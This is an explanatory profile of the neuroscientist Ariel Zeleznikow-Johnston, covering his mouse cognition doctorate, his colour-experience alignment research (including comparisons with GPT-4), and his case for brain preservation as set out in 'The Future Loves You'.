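# Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston: neuroscientist and advocate of brain preservation

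## Who is Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, and what did he study for his doctorate?

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston is an Australian neuroscientist who studies conscious experience at Monash University in Melbourne. He also campaigns for brain preservation, which means keeping dying people's brains intact so that later generations might revive them. Outside his field he is known mainly for *The Future Loves You: How and Why We Should Abolish Death*, a book for general readers in which he argues that everyone should have access to brain preservation. He has since argued that it could also reduce the risk from advanced AI.

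He completed his PhD at the University of Melbourne in 2019. Neurotree, a user-edited database of academic lineages, lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at Monash from the same year, under Nao Tsuchiya. Tsuchiya leads the Monash Neuroscience of Consciousness laboratory, which looks for the link between consciousness and its physical substrate, according to its page *Nao Tsuchiya Lab home*. Zeleznikow-Johnston's work there includes research on how people experience colour. He was still a research fellow there in October 2025, when the hosts of the University of Melbourne podcast Let's Talk SciComm interviewed him for *Episode 115*.

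His public work on preservation dates mostly from 2024. Penguin published the book that November, and a Foresight Institute speaker biography had announced it as his first for a general audience. He also works with the Brain Preservation Foundation, a nonprofit that has run a prize for preservation methods. He writes its official newsletter, *Preserving Hope*, and in June 2025 he published *Standards & Accreditation*, a post on how to set standards for the quality of a preserved brain.

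He is open about his personal stake. According to his speaker biography for a 2025 festival (World Science Festival, *Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston*), he hopes to speed up medical infrastructure "that will help prevent him and everyone else from dying". On the podcast, he said his interest came from science fiction. He had long wondered whether stasis, in which space travellers sleep unchanged between stars, was a good story that could never work, like time travel, or something medicine could do in principle. Neuroscience attracted him because it joined biology and medicine to the question of what a mind is.

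### Four terms

Brain preservation here means fixing or cooling a brain at the end of life so that its structure lasts, in the hope that someone can one day revive the person. Fixing treats the tissue with a chemical, usually an aldehyde such as formaldehyde, that holds its proteins in place and stops decay. A brain can also be fixed first and then stored cold. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *refactoring cryonics as structural brain preservation* discusses cheaper proposals that need no deep cold, such as embedding the fixed brain in paraffin or resin, or leaving it in the fixative.

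Cryonics is the preservation of a body or brain at very low temperature after legal death, again in the hope of later revival. It overlaps with brain preservation. The Cryonics Society describes the case of Perry, a longtime employee of the cryonics organisation Alcor Life Extension Foundation, who had signed up to have only his brain preserved. Alcor's team stood by as he was dying and took him to its facility in Scottsdale immediately after his legal death.

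A connectome is the full set of connections between the neurons of a brain. The FlyWire Consortium completed one for the adult fruit fly in October 2024. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* (2026), it covers 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections.

A whole brain emulation would go further than a map. It would digitally reproduce a particular brain's internal causal structure closely enough to behave as that brain would. The same essay uses two examples to distinguish emulation from simulation. A weather simulation predicts next week's temperature fairly well but then drifts from the real weather, because it approximates the underlying processes coarsely. A program that emulates an old games console recreates the logic of the hardware, so a game runs on it as it did on the original machine. Nobody yet knows how much biological detail a brain emulation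 would need. Many advocates of preservation see emulation as one way a preserved person might return.

### The doctoral question

His doctorate was about learning in living mice. It trained him to measure behaviour, to alter it through genes, drugs and housing, and to analyse the results trial by trial. This background is relevant to his writing about what memory is and how the brain supports it. But he did not test preservation, so the doctorate gives him no special authority on whether a preserved brain retains a person's memories.

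For his doctorate, Zeleznikow-Johnston studied how genes and environment together shape cognition. A genetic change that impairs learning may do more harm in dull surroundings than in stimulating ones, and an experimenter who varies only the gene or only the surroundings will miss that. Anthony Hannan, the last-named author of Zeleznikow-Johnston's 2018 mouse paper, had been studying the same problem on a larger scale. Research Data Australia's *Gene-environment interactions, experience-dependent plasticity and pathogenic mechanisms in mouse models* records a grant Hannan held from 2011 to 2016 to study how genes and environment combine to affect susceptibility to brain disorders.

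The thesis, *Characterising Gene-Environment Interaction Effects on Cognition*, examined one genetic factor, the loss of a receptor called mGlu5, and one environmental factor, enrichment, which means housing laboratory animals with more opportunity for mental stimulation and exercise than standard cages give. Its full title suggests that he tested mice without the receptor under enriched conditions. The 2017 and 2018 papers report on the two factors separately. The 2017 paper concerns enrichment in ordinary laboratory mice, and all the animals in the 2018 paper lived in standard cages, so neither paper shows whether enrichment helps mice that lack the receptor.

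### How a mouse uses a touchscreen

All of these experiments used touchscreen chambers, small automated boxes in which a mouse touches shapes on a screen with its nose to earn a drop of strawberry milk. The method is useful because it resembles computerised tests for people, and because a machine can run and record hundreds of trials without a person influencing the results. The researchers keep the mice at about 85% of their normal weight so that they are motivated to work for the milk. Before testing, each mouse learns to collect the reward, touch a lit shape, and start each trial itself.

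In visual discrimination, the simplest of the tasks, the screen shows two striped patterns at right angles to each other. Touching one of them always earns milk, whichever side it appears on. If the mouse touches the other, the light in the box comes on for five seconds, no milk arrives, and the program repeats the trial until the mouse chooses correctly. These repeats, called correction trials, do not count towards the session's 30 trials, but their number shows how long an animal takes to abandon a wrong choice. A mouse passes when it chooses correctly 80% of the time in two consecutive sessions.

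Reversal begins in the next session. The patterns stay the same but the rule flips, so the pattern that was rewarded now brings the timeout. At first the mouse scores below 50% and has to suppress its old habit. Once it scores above 50%, it is mostly learning the new rule. Psychologists call the ability to make this switch cognitive flexibility, which schizophrenia impairs.

The extinction task tests something similar with a single white square. For five sessions, the mouse gets milk when it touches the square. The milk then stops, and the experimenters record how often the mouse still touches the square over the next seven sessions.

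A different task, called trial-unique non-matching to location, tests working memory. A square lights up in one of five positions and the mouse touches it. After a delay, the mouse goes to the back of the box to bring up two squares, one in the old position and one in a new one. It is rewarded only for touching the square in the new position. A longer delay makes the location harder to remember. Moving the two squares closer together instead tests pattern separation, the ability to tell similar memories apart.

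### Enrichment, and the loss of a receptor

*Environmental enrichment enhances cognitive flexibility in C57BL/6 mice* (2017) compared enriched with standard housing in a common laboratory strain. Zeleznikow-Johnston and his co-authors had expected enrichment to help on every task, and they presented the results as partial confirmation. Enrichment improved visual discrimination and reversal learning, but they found no significant effect on pattern separation, working memory or any other cognitive measure. The enriched mice were also less active in the chambers, which complicates the comparison a little because the groups differed in their activity during the test as well as their housing.

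The genetic half followed a year later in *Touchscreen testing reveals clinically relevant cognitive abnormalities in a mouse model* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Renoir and colleagues, 2018), a study of male mice that lack the mGlu5 receptor. This receptor responds to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger, and adjusts the activity of NMDA receptors, another type of glutamate receptor that is important for learning. In healthy people, drugs that block NMDA receptors cause thinking problems like those of schizophrenia, so researchers use mice without mGlu5 as a partial model of the illness. Earlier experiments had shown that these mice do badly in mazes. The team wanted to know whether the mice's problems extended beyond memory for places.

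It did. With 11 or 12 animals in each group, the mice without the receptor did worse than their normal littermates at each stage:

| What the team counted | Mice without mGlu5 relative to normal mice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correction trials, visual discrimination | 2.04 times | 1.59 to 2.61 |
| Correction trials, early reversal | 3.15 times | 1.75 to 5.68 |
| Correction trials, late reversal | 1.92 times | 1.39 to 2.64 |
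| Touches on the unrewarded square, extinction | 1.50 times | 1.29 to 1.74 |

The figures in the middle column are incidence rate ratios, which compare how often something happens in two groups after adjusting for other influences, in this case the session, the position of the pattern on the screen and which pattern was rewarded. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The 2.04 for visual discrimination means that a mouse without the receptor is expected to need about twenty correction trials for every ten a normal mouse needs, with a plausible range of roughly sixteen to twenty-six. The estimate for early reversal is higher but much less precise, with a range of eighteen to fifty-seven for every ten, as one might expect from about two dozen mice. It is fairly certain that the effect exists, but not that it is exactly threefold.

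The kind of impairment is harder to identify. The mice may get stuck in a habit, a tendency called perseveration, or they may learn slowly and so make more mistakes of every sort. To separate the two, the team divided each animal's correction trials by its number of errors. In discrimination, the mice without the receptor needed more correction trials per error than normal mice, which suggests perseveration. In early reversal, where perseveration should impair them most, they made more errors than normal mice but did not differ significantly in correction trials per error.

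The extinction results do not settle the matter either. The mice without mGlu5 touched the unrewarded square more often from the first day, and their responses then declined at the same rate as those of normal mice. The team interpreted the higher response level as a sign of perseveration. But these mice had also started trials faster in the earlier tasks, with a median of about 6 seconds compared with 15, so a general readiness to respond could partly explain the difference. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues concluded that both flexibility and basic associative learning were impaired.

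To study working memory, they trained normal mice on the location task until performance was steady, then gave each mouse five days of injections with MTEP, a drug that blocks mGlu5, and five days of injections with salt water. The drug made no detectable difference. The odds of a correct choice under MTEP were 0.96 times those under salt water, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.08, which is consistent with a small impairment but not a large one. Longer delays reliably lowered the score, so the task was sensitive enough to detect an increase in difficulty.

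Earlier studies had found that blocking mGlu5 harms working memory, but most of them used an older drug that also acts on NMDA receptors, and some used mazes in which poor navigation can be mistaken for poor memory. The team suggested that mice may need mGlu5 to learn a task but not to perform it once they know it. The data fit this suggestion, but they don't show that working memory is normal in mice born without the receptor. Those mice never took the location test, and giving trained adults a drug for a few days may not have the same effect as lacking the gene for life.

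### When the test changes the animal

Zeleznikow-Johnston also co-authored a later study that bears on the method. *A Preclinical Model of Computerized Cognitive Training* (2021) began as a search for memory loss in APP/PS1 mice, a strain with mutations that produce features of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers tested one group on the location task at 8 to 11 months of age and another at 13 to 16 months. The older group also learned to match three images to three places over 50 days of training. Groups were small, with 7 to 12 animals, and all the mice were male.

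No deficit appeared at any age, although maze experiments had repeatedly found one in this strain. The team suspected that months of daily touchscreen work had acted as a treatment. They tested this in the Morris water maze, a pool of cloudy water where mice have to learn the location of a hidden platform. Touchscreen-trained mice learned the maze better than mice that had never seen a touchscreen. The trained mice, both normal and Alzheimer's-model, also had more dividing cells and more immature neurons in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where new neurons form in adult mice.

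To count those cells, the researchers fixed half of each brain in paraformaldehyde and froze it. This is routine laboratory practice, and paraformaldehyde belongs to the same family of chemicals that some brain preservation procedures use. The researchers did not examine whether the fixed tissue still held what the mouse had learned.

The study supports the claim that the whole touchscreen regime changes the animals, but it doesn't isolate the mental practice as the cause. The trained mice had spent months on restricted food, while the untrained mice in the maze had eaten freely. Calorie restriction can by itself improve cognition in ageing rodents and raise the number of new neurons. The training also involved exercise and novelty.

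It also bears on the 2017 enrichment experiment. If touchscreen training is itself a form of enrichment, the mice from the standard cages received some at every session, so the difference in enrichment between the two groups may have been smaller than intended. That could be one reason why some of the expected gains did not appear.

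## What has he found out about conscious experience at Monash?

At Monash, Zeleznikow-Johnston moved from studying what mice learn to studying what people experience, mainly colour. He took up the old problem of whether two people who both call a tomato red experience the same colour. Each learned the word from tomatoes and other red things, so they would use it for the same objects even if tomatoes looked to one of them the way grass looks to the other, and further talk wouldn't reveal the difference. John Locke described a version of this case, which philosophers now call the inverted spectrum.

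Tsuchiya's laboratory asks people to compare experiences instead of describing them. Nearly everyone can say that red is more like orange than like blue, even though hardly anyone can say what red is like. Researchers call the felt qualities of experience qualia. A qualia structure is the pattern of similarities and differences among a person's experiences, such as how alike each pair of colours looks. To estimate this structure, experimenters collect ratings for many pairs of colours and enter them in a table of dissimilarities. They then place each colour as a point in space so that the distances between points fit the ratings.

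Psychologists had long been building colour spaces from such ratings. Paßler and Doerig (2024) explain in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* that the hues form a ring in these spaces, although the wavelengths of light run along a line. Tsuchiya's group and Masafumi Oizumi's at the University of Tokyo have since contributed a way to compare two people's spaces without assuming which colours correspond.

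### Matching colours without their names

The usual comparison matches red with red and blue with blue across two tables, then calculates how strongly the tables correlate. This assumes that a red patch gives both people the same experience, which is the point in question. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) instead used unsupervised alignment, which ignores the labels and looks for the matching that makes the distances within the two tables agree best. The researchers then used the labels to check whether red had been matched with red.

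The mathematical tool is Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. It looks for the matching Γ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢⱼₖₗ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity between colours i and j in the first person's table, and D′ₖₗ is the same for colours k and l in the second person's. Γᵢₖ is the weight of the match between the first person's colour i and the second person's colour k, and Γⱼₗ is the same for j and l. The sum runs over every choice of i, j, k and l. A term is large when two colours far apart for one person are matched with two colours close together for the other. Every colour must carry the same total weight, so no matching can lower the error by leaving out colours that fit poorly.

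A made-up example with three colours shows how this works. Person A rates red and orange 2 apart, red and blue 5 apart, and orange and blue 4 apart. Person B has three unnamed experiences, a, b and c, with a and b 4 apart, a and c 2 apart, and b and c 5 apart.

Suppose first that a is red, b is orange and c is blue. B's distances of 4, 2 and 5 are then compared with A's distances of 2, 5 and 4. The squared differences are 4, 9 and 1, which add up to 14. (The full formula counts each pair in both directions, which doubles the total for every matching and so doesn't affect which matching has the smallest error.) Now suppose a is orange, b is blue and c is red. A's distances, in the same order, are then also 4, 2 and 5, so the error is zero. The other five matchings all have larger errors.

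The answer is unique only because the three distances differ. If every distance were 3 for both people, all six matchings would have zero error, and the ratings couldn't show which was right. Partial symmetry leaves some of the same ambiguity, since if red and orange were equally far from blue, swapping them would add no error. An inverted spectrum would go undetected for the same reason if colour space were symmetrical enough. But human colour space is asymmetrical. Blues can look darker than yellows, for example, and such irregularities help to determine the matching.

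There are too many ways to match 93 colours to try them all, and a search can settle on a matching that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The team therefore ran each search 200 times, with different starting points and settings, and kept the result with the lowest error.

### The test with 93 colours

Participants did the experiment online on their own screens. Two coloured circles appeared for a quarter of a second, and the participant then rated how different they looked, from 0 to 7. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, which is too many for one sitting, so each person with typical colour vision rated 162 pairs, twice each. After excluding people who answered inattentively or inconsistently, the team had 426 participants with typical colour vision.

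They also recruited 548 people who described themselves as colour blind and gave them a version of the Ishihara test, which involves reading numbers made of coloured dots. The team excluded people who read the standard plates too well, and those who seemed to be faking because they failed plates that are legible without typical colour vision. That left 257 people, most of whom probably had some form of red-green deficiency.

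No individual had given enough ratings to fill a full table, so the researchers compared groups. They randomly drew two groups of 128 people, pooled 75 ratings from each person, and aligned the two resulting structures. They repeated this 20 times for each kind of comparison.

| Groups compared | Correct colour is the best match | Correct colour in the best three | Correct colour in the best five | Ordinary correlation, one example |
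|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% | |

The alignment works well within either population. It finds an exact match only half the time, but many of the 93 colours are close neighbours, and the rise to 94% suggests that most misses were between similar shades. The alignment nearly fails between the two populations, even though the correlation of 0.66 would normally count as respectable. Kawakita and colleagues put this down to reds and greens, which lie close together for colour-blind people and far apart for others.

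The two groups' experiences may still have much in common despite the near-chance matching. The overall structures look alike, and in the team's simulations, matching ranged from near-perfect to chance level for pairs of structures that all correlated at about 0.7. The colour-blind participants also did a slightly different version of the task, with a scale from −4 to 4 (without zero) and different positions for the circles. This may have added to the mismatch, though one would expect reds and greens to be close together given these participants' eyesight.

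The larger limitation is that the study compares groups. Averaging over 128 people could hide a few with very unusual colour experience, so the study can't show whether any two people experience red the same way. The team estimates that aligning individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person. Tsuchiya and Oizumi have since co-authored a 2026 preprint on individual alignment, led by Togashi, but Zeleznikow-Johnston is not an author.

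He shares first authorship of the 2025 paper with Genji Kawakita and Ken Takeda. He and Tsuchiya designed and ran the experiments. Kawakita and Oizumi had the initial idea for the analysis, and the alignment method came mainly from his colleagues in Tokyo.

### Young children and the edge of vision

If colour structure depended heavily on learning colour words, young children's should differ from adults'. Yusuke Moriguchi of Kyoto University led a study to test this, with Zeleznikow-Johnston as fourth of seven authors. According to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), the team tested Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults. Participants rated pairs drawn from nine colours on a four-point scale, using a touch panel so that they needed little language. About half of the three-year-olds finished the task and answered reliably.

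The children's structures closely resembled the adults' in both countries. Moriguchi and his co-authors also reported small changes with age for certain pairs, but these are doubtful. In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age, and do they reveal anything about qualia?*, Bosten and Franklin (2025) simulated children by adding noise to real adults' ratings, including random answers at a rate of 20% for three-year-olds and 5% for twelve-year-olds. The simulated children showed the same age trends. When a pair's rating is near one end of the four-point scale, careless answers can err in only one direction, so noise shifts the average as well as spreading the scores.

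That criticism doesn't undermine the main finding and if anything supports it, since noise would make children look less like adults than they are. Moriguchi's team published a reply whose title repeats the claim of similarity. However, the study compared participants with adults by correlating each participant's ratings with the adult average, which assumes that each colour corresponds to the colour with the same name. The result shows that matching red with red fits well, but the study did not search for other matchings that might fit as well.

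Zeleznikow-Johnston led an earlier study that compared how colours look in different parts of the same person's view. The retina has fewer colour-sensitive cone cells away from its centre, and some philosophers and scientists have concluded that the colour people seem to see at the edge of vision is an illusion. For *Are Color Experiences the Same across the Visual Field?* (2023), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Aizawa and colleagues collected similarity judgements for colours at the centre of vision and 60 degrees away from it. They designed the task to rule out eye movements, memory and expectation as explanations. With large patches of colour, the similarity relations were equivalent in the two places.

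The size of the patches matters. According to *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* (2022), colour perception is worse away from the centre, but a basic form of it extends surprisingly far out when the stimuli are enlarged. Earlier research also found that people looking around a real scene often fail to notice when an experimenter removes the colour from most of their periphery. Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues set out to explain this in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (2026). The 2023 result is about what people can experience when a large patch appears at the edge of their vision, and it doesn't show that they experience full colour there all the time.

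### Colours without eyes

The alignment needs only a table of dissimilarities, which a language model can produce. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Tsuchiya and Oizumi compared the human ratings of the 93 colours with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models received each colour as a hex code, the string of characters that specifies a colour on a web page. *Scientific Reports* published the paper in 2024.

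GPT-4's structure matched that of people with typical colour vision for 91.4% of the colours and GPT-3.5's for 11.8%, compared with 1.08% expected by chance. Two standard colour-space formulas, RGB and LAB, matched for only 5.38% and 4.30%, so GPT-4 was not simply calculating distances from the colour codes. LAB matched fewer colours than GPT-3.5 even though it correlated better with the human ratings (0.71 against 0.62), which again shows that correlation can miss differences in structure.

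The human table in this study averaged all 426 participants with typical vision, so it contained much less noise than a table from 128 people. GPT-4's 91.4% match therefore doesn't show that it is more like people than people are like one another, even though groups of people matched only 51% of the time. Both models have long been superseded, so the result is best read as an early one.

The match is not evidence that GPT-4 saw anything. People have written a great deal about which colours resemble which, and a model trained on that writing could learn the pattern without experiencing colour. Kawakita and his co-authors decline to claim that language models are conscious or have qualia like ours. The colour-blind group's structure matched GPT-4's only at chance level, yet nobody doubts that colour-blind people have visual experiences. Structural matching can help compare experiences between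 beings we already believe have them, but it cannot show whether a system has any.

### Does structure settle what red is like?

If a language model can learn the pattern from text, people's ratings might also reflect what they know about colours, as well as how colours look to them. Kawakita and colleagues accept that judgements may include such information, but two of the other results suggest that it doesn't fully explain them. The colour-blind participants were native English speakers who knew the same words, yet the structure of their judgements differed from that of other speakers in the places you would expect from their eyesight. Three-year-olds know much less about colour terms than adults do, but the structure of their judgements was similar.

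Similarity ratings are also hard to interpret because seeing involves many stages. Bosten and Franklin point out that models of basic colour signals early in the visual system already account well for the ratings, so the ratings cannot isolate whatever is specific to experience. Paßler and Doerig are more sympathetic to the approach but agree that ratings are behaviour. They regard a colour space as a proxy for the structure of experience, perhaps the only one available, and think it is reliable only if the brain activity behind the experience also shapes the report in an orderly way.

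Even perfect ratings might miss some differences in experience. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, argues that two people's colour experiences could differ throughout while the relations among them stay the same. The 2025 paper allows for this. It treats matching structure as necessary for two people to have the same experience, but does not claim that it is sufficient. A workshop version had put the conclusion more strongly, stating that one typical person's red "is indeed" another's "from a structural perspective". The journal version uses the phrase "relationally equivalent" instead.

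In lecture slides from October 2025, Tsuchiya goes further and bases the approach on the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them (Tsuchiya, 2025). According to the lemma, if two objects in a category have the same relations to everything else in it, they are the same for all purposes within that category. Applied to experience, this would mean that the redness of red consists entirely of its relations to other experiences, so an inversion that preserved every relation would not change the experience.

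The theorem is sound, but applying it to experience requires two further assumptions. One is that experiences form a category whose maps capture everything about how they feel, which someone like Allen denies. The other is that researchers can get close enough to the full set of relations, whereas the experiments measured only one relation, similarity, among 93 colours. More data would help with the second assumption but not the first. Kawakita and colleagues suggest adding comparisons across the senses, since a colour's likeness to a musical tone could distinguish colours that seem interchangeable when compared only with other colours.

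The mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's account of physics. If a theory specifies only that some items stand in some relations with a certain pattern, any collection of the right size will satisfy it, because one can always define relations that produce the pattern. In a theory of experience like this, redness would be a position in a diagram that anything could occupy. A structuralist can reply that the relation is specifically felt similarity, but this brings in a felt quality that the relations were supposed to explain.

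*Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) proposes to meet Newman's objection by combining the method with integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with the causal structure that a physical system has from its own point of view. Red would have its own inner structure, and its likeness to orange would follow from that structure. Colour is a hard case for the theory because the theory starts from introspection, and redness seems to have no parts to introspect. Similarity ratings could make up for this. Researchers would work out the causal structures of the groups of neurons behind different colours and check whether the similarities between those structures matched the ones that people report.

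Nobody has done this yet. Researchers don't know which neurons to use, the calculation is extremely demanding, and the proposal gives only a placeholder for the structure it expects for each colour. The answer to Newman also depends on accepting the theory's central identity, which the proposal presents as a conjecture. Zeleznikow-Johnston did not co-write the proposal, but he is second author of a 2025 preprint it cites, *Common phenomenal and neural substrate geometry in visual motion perception*, which extends the structural approach from colour to motion and to the brain activity underlying it.

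## Why does he think death could be abolished, and how have readers responded?

While studying colour at Monash, Zeleznikow-Johnston was also working out whether medicine could hold a dying person in stasis until a cure exists. He traces the idea to science fiction and the history of medicine. On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Should we try to live forever?* (2025), he told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that doctors not long ago had no anaesthesia and no treatment for infections, which made him wonder what they could do a century from now. He gave a more personal reason to the doctors Henry Bair and Tyler Johnson in *Abolishing Death*, an interview for The Doctor's Art. He found it disheartening to live now and not later, when medicine could do more for him and his family. Stasis would be a way round that, but he had never seen a rigorous analysis of whether it could work. Advances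 in neuroscience over the past five to ten years persuaded him that it might.

He set out his answer in *The Future Loves You*, published by Penguin's Allen Lane imprint, with a paperback in November 2025. Zeleznikow-Johnston agreed when Bair suggested that the book was about a pause button for people who are dying. Despite its subtitle, it does not promise immortality, and he expects the heat death of the universe to kill everyone eventually.

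### The argument

His case has six steps:

1. People die when they permanently lose their personal identity.
2. Personal identity rests on psychological properties, chiefly memories, personality and desires.
3. The structure of the brain encodes those properties.
4. Existing methods can preserve that structure.
5. Later technology might restore the person from it.
6. Dying people should therefore have the choice of preservation.

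The first step in his argument departs from the legal definition of death. He says doctors hardly needed a definition until the middle of the twentieth century, because they could do nothing for a patient whose heart or breathing had stopped. Mechanical ventilators and heart-lung bypass machines changed that. A patient on bypass can have no heartbeat and still recover, so a stopped heart turned out to be a sign that death was near rather than death itself. In the early 1980s most of the United States adopted the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which counts people as dead if they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or all functions of the brain.

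Zeleznikow-Johnston sees two problems with the brain criterion for death. Some patients whom doctors declare brain-dead still have a working hypothalamus, which regulates temperature and hormones, so doctors already disregard functions they think don't matter. Which damage counts as irreversible also depends on technology, and implants are starting to compensate for some kinds of brain and nerve damage. He concludes that the functions that matter are the ones that make someone a particular person. On this view, a well-preserved person might not be dead. Oddly, nobody could settle the question at the time of preservation, because the answer depends partly on what later generations learn to do.

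Johnson, who treats cancer patients, asked whether someone with advanced Alzheimer's disease is already dead despite still walking about. Zeleznikow-Johnston replied that a person clearly survives a concussion and clearly doesn't survive the destruction of the cortex. He called the cases in between a blurry continuum and said it wasn't for him alone to draw the line. Dementia also complicates his advice to use preservation only when terminally ill, because someone with Alzheimer's who waited that long might preserve a brain that had already lost much of what preservation is meant to save.

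For the third step he often cites an operation in which surgeons cool the patient to about 18–20°C to repair certain blood vessels. At that temperature the heart stops and an EEG detects no brain activity, and the surgeons have 45 to 60 minutes to work. He puts survival at over 90%, and says patients keep their long-term memories, though they may lose some from around the time of the operation. Long-term memory must therefore lie in something that outlasts electrical activity. But a cooled patient's cells are alive and their molecules still work, so the operation doesn't show that the structure left in chemically fixed tissue is enough.

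### How aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation works

The fourth step depends mainly on aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC), which he considers the best method available. Costandi (2026), in *Afterlife*, credits the method to Aurelia Song and Gregory Fahy. The work took place at the company 21st Century Medicine and appeared in the journal *Cryobiology* in 2015.

The researchers first pump glutaraldehyde, a fixative, through the brain's blood vessels. It forms chemical links that anchor proteins to the cell's internal scaffolding and stop enzymes from working. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*, almost all normal decay ends within a few minutes, and after an hour the brain can sit at room temperature for days without significant change.

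The next step is to add a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze that keeps ice crystals from forming. The team used ethylene glycol and introduced it over several hours, as The Register's *Boffins freeze brains, then thaw them* (2016) reported. The brain is then stored at −135°C. Without ice crystals, the tissue vitrifies, or sets as a glass, so its molecules stay in the same disordered arrangement but practically stop moving. Zeleznikow-Johnston thinks the cold is needed because fixation doesn't fully hold the fatty membranes of neurons in place, and they might drift over the years. A less extreme temperature might be enough, and would make storage cheaper.

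The innovation is to fix the brain before adding cryoprotectants, which act as antifreeze. Concentrated cryoprotectants draw water out of cells, and *Structural brain preservation* (2024) explains that they have to be added gradually to limit the damage. Fixation keeps the brain from deteriorating in the meantime. The company's earlier method, which didn't use fixation, had shrunk brains to half their size.

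The Brain Preservation Foundation tested the method for its prize. In September 2015, its president, Kenneth Hayworth, and the writer Michael Shermer, a member of its advisory board, watched the full procedure on a rabbit. The Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* records that the fixative went into the carotid arteries of a live animal and that the brain came out of cold storage the next day. Hayworth also watched the team rewarm a pig's brain, saw no sign of ice damage, and took samples for electron microscopy. The Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* shows synapses that look as good as those in the fixed tissue researchers normally use to map connections, and nerve fibres that appear traceable. The main flaw was abnormal clumps of lipid, which did not seem to interfere with tracing.

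That is strong evidence that ASC can preserve fine structure in a large brain, but it comes from small samples. The Foundation imaged one roughly random spot in each of four sections, plus several other regions, and the largest volume it released measures about 27 by 28 by 33 micrometres, narrower than a typical human hair. The rabbit's brain was in storage for a day, so the claim that a brain would last a century is a prediction from physics. The Foundation had also helped fund the work it was judging.

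Fixation kills the tissue. It stops signalling between cells, protein production and the rest of the brain's physiology, and nobody knows how to reverse it. Fortune (2018) reported that the founders of Nectome, a start-up that set out to offer the procedure to people, described it as "100% fatal".

Ordinary cryonics generally skips the fixative, so it might be possible to warm the brain and restart it. The difficulty is that the cryoprotectant dehydrates the brain. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2026), two mouse brains fell to about 45% of normal mass after receiving cryoprotectant gradually. The researchers reduced the loss by alternating the cryoprotectant with a rehydrating solution, but when they used enough cycles to keep the brain at its normal mass, it swelled as they washed the cryoprotectant out.

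Fahy's group reported in *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification* that it could preserve the fine structure of whole brains without fixation. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a commentary on that paper, points out that synapses were visible but nobody could follow individual nerve fibres through the shrunken tissue. Zeleznikow-Johnston accepts that such a brain may still hold every memory, but he objects that there is no good way to check.

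### Preservation now, revival much later

He treats preservation and revival as separate problems and considers revival much harder. He told Greenberg that current techniques are compatible with a "double-digit percentage chance" of someday reviving a person, but that revival is at least decades away. A person whose brain has been chemically fixed might be revived biologically, by some technology nobody can yet describe, or as a whole brain emulation. He thinks emulation is more likely, and admits that this is uncomfortable because most people would prefer biological revival.

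To make an emulation, researchers would scan the brain at close to nanometre resolution, record which neurons connect and which receptors they use, and rebuild the network in software. They would also need to know how each type of neuron behaves and how its connections change with learning. Costandi illustrates the scale with the work of a Harvard-led team, which cut a cubic millimetre of human brain into more than 5,000 slices and produced 1,400 terabytes of data by imaging them. At that rate, a brain of 1.3 litres would produce about 1.8 billion terabytes.

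Jason Shepherd, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah, raised another objection in Salon's *Death seems "kind of arbitrary"* (2024). He said that synapses change constantly, so a scan would capture only one moment, and that the brain's ongoing exchange with the body also contributes to our sense of self. Zeleznikow-Johnston answered that static structure is enough to hold memories and personality. If he is right, a snapshot would be enough, since a person waking tomorrow also starts from the synapses they had tonight. He partly concedes the point about the body, saying that the head would probably suffice but that he would preserve the whole body if possible, because its structure also holds useful information.

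Nobody can test the whole chain in advance. Johnson raised this several times and called going into stasis a leap of faith in technology. Zeleznikow-Johnston replied that he was extrapolating from past progress, as he would about air travel or investments, and that there can be no absolute proof until someone is revived. The comparison favors his side, because people who forecast air travel can look at many earlier aircraft, whereas no one has ever revived a fixed brain. Progress can show only that the intermediate steps work, such as tracing more of the connections in preserved tissue or emulating small animals. A terminally ill patient might still reasonably accept a poor chance of revival, since the alternative is no chance.

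### Would the revived person be a copy?

If everything worked, an emulation would wake up with a dead woman's memories. The philosopher David Skrbina told Salon that it would be like a clone that could fool her family: "It's still two beings, two conscious entities, not one." The philosopher Luke Roelofs of New York University asked whether the new consciousness would be hers or merely resemble hers.

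Zeleznikow-Johnston replies that people already survive the changes that seem to make an emulation a copy. The brain replaces its proteins every few weeks or months, so survival can't require the same matter. It can't require unbroken consciousness either, because patients survive anaesthesia and deep cooling. He argues that survival therefore depends on psychological continuity, which an accurate emulation would have.

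These examples rule out some rival theories but not all. In each, a single living brain continues throughout while its matter changes piece by piece. Someone who thinks survival requires the same brain can accept both examples and still deny that a scan preserves anyone.

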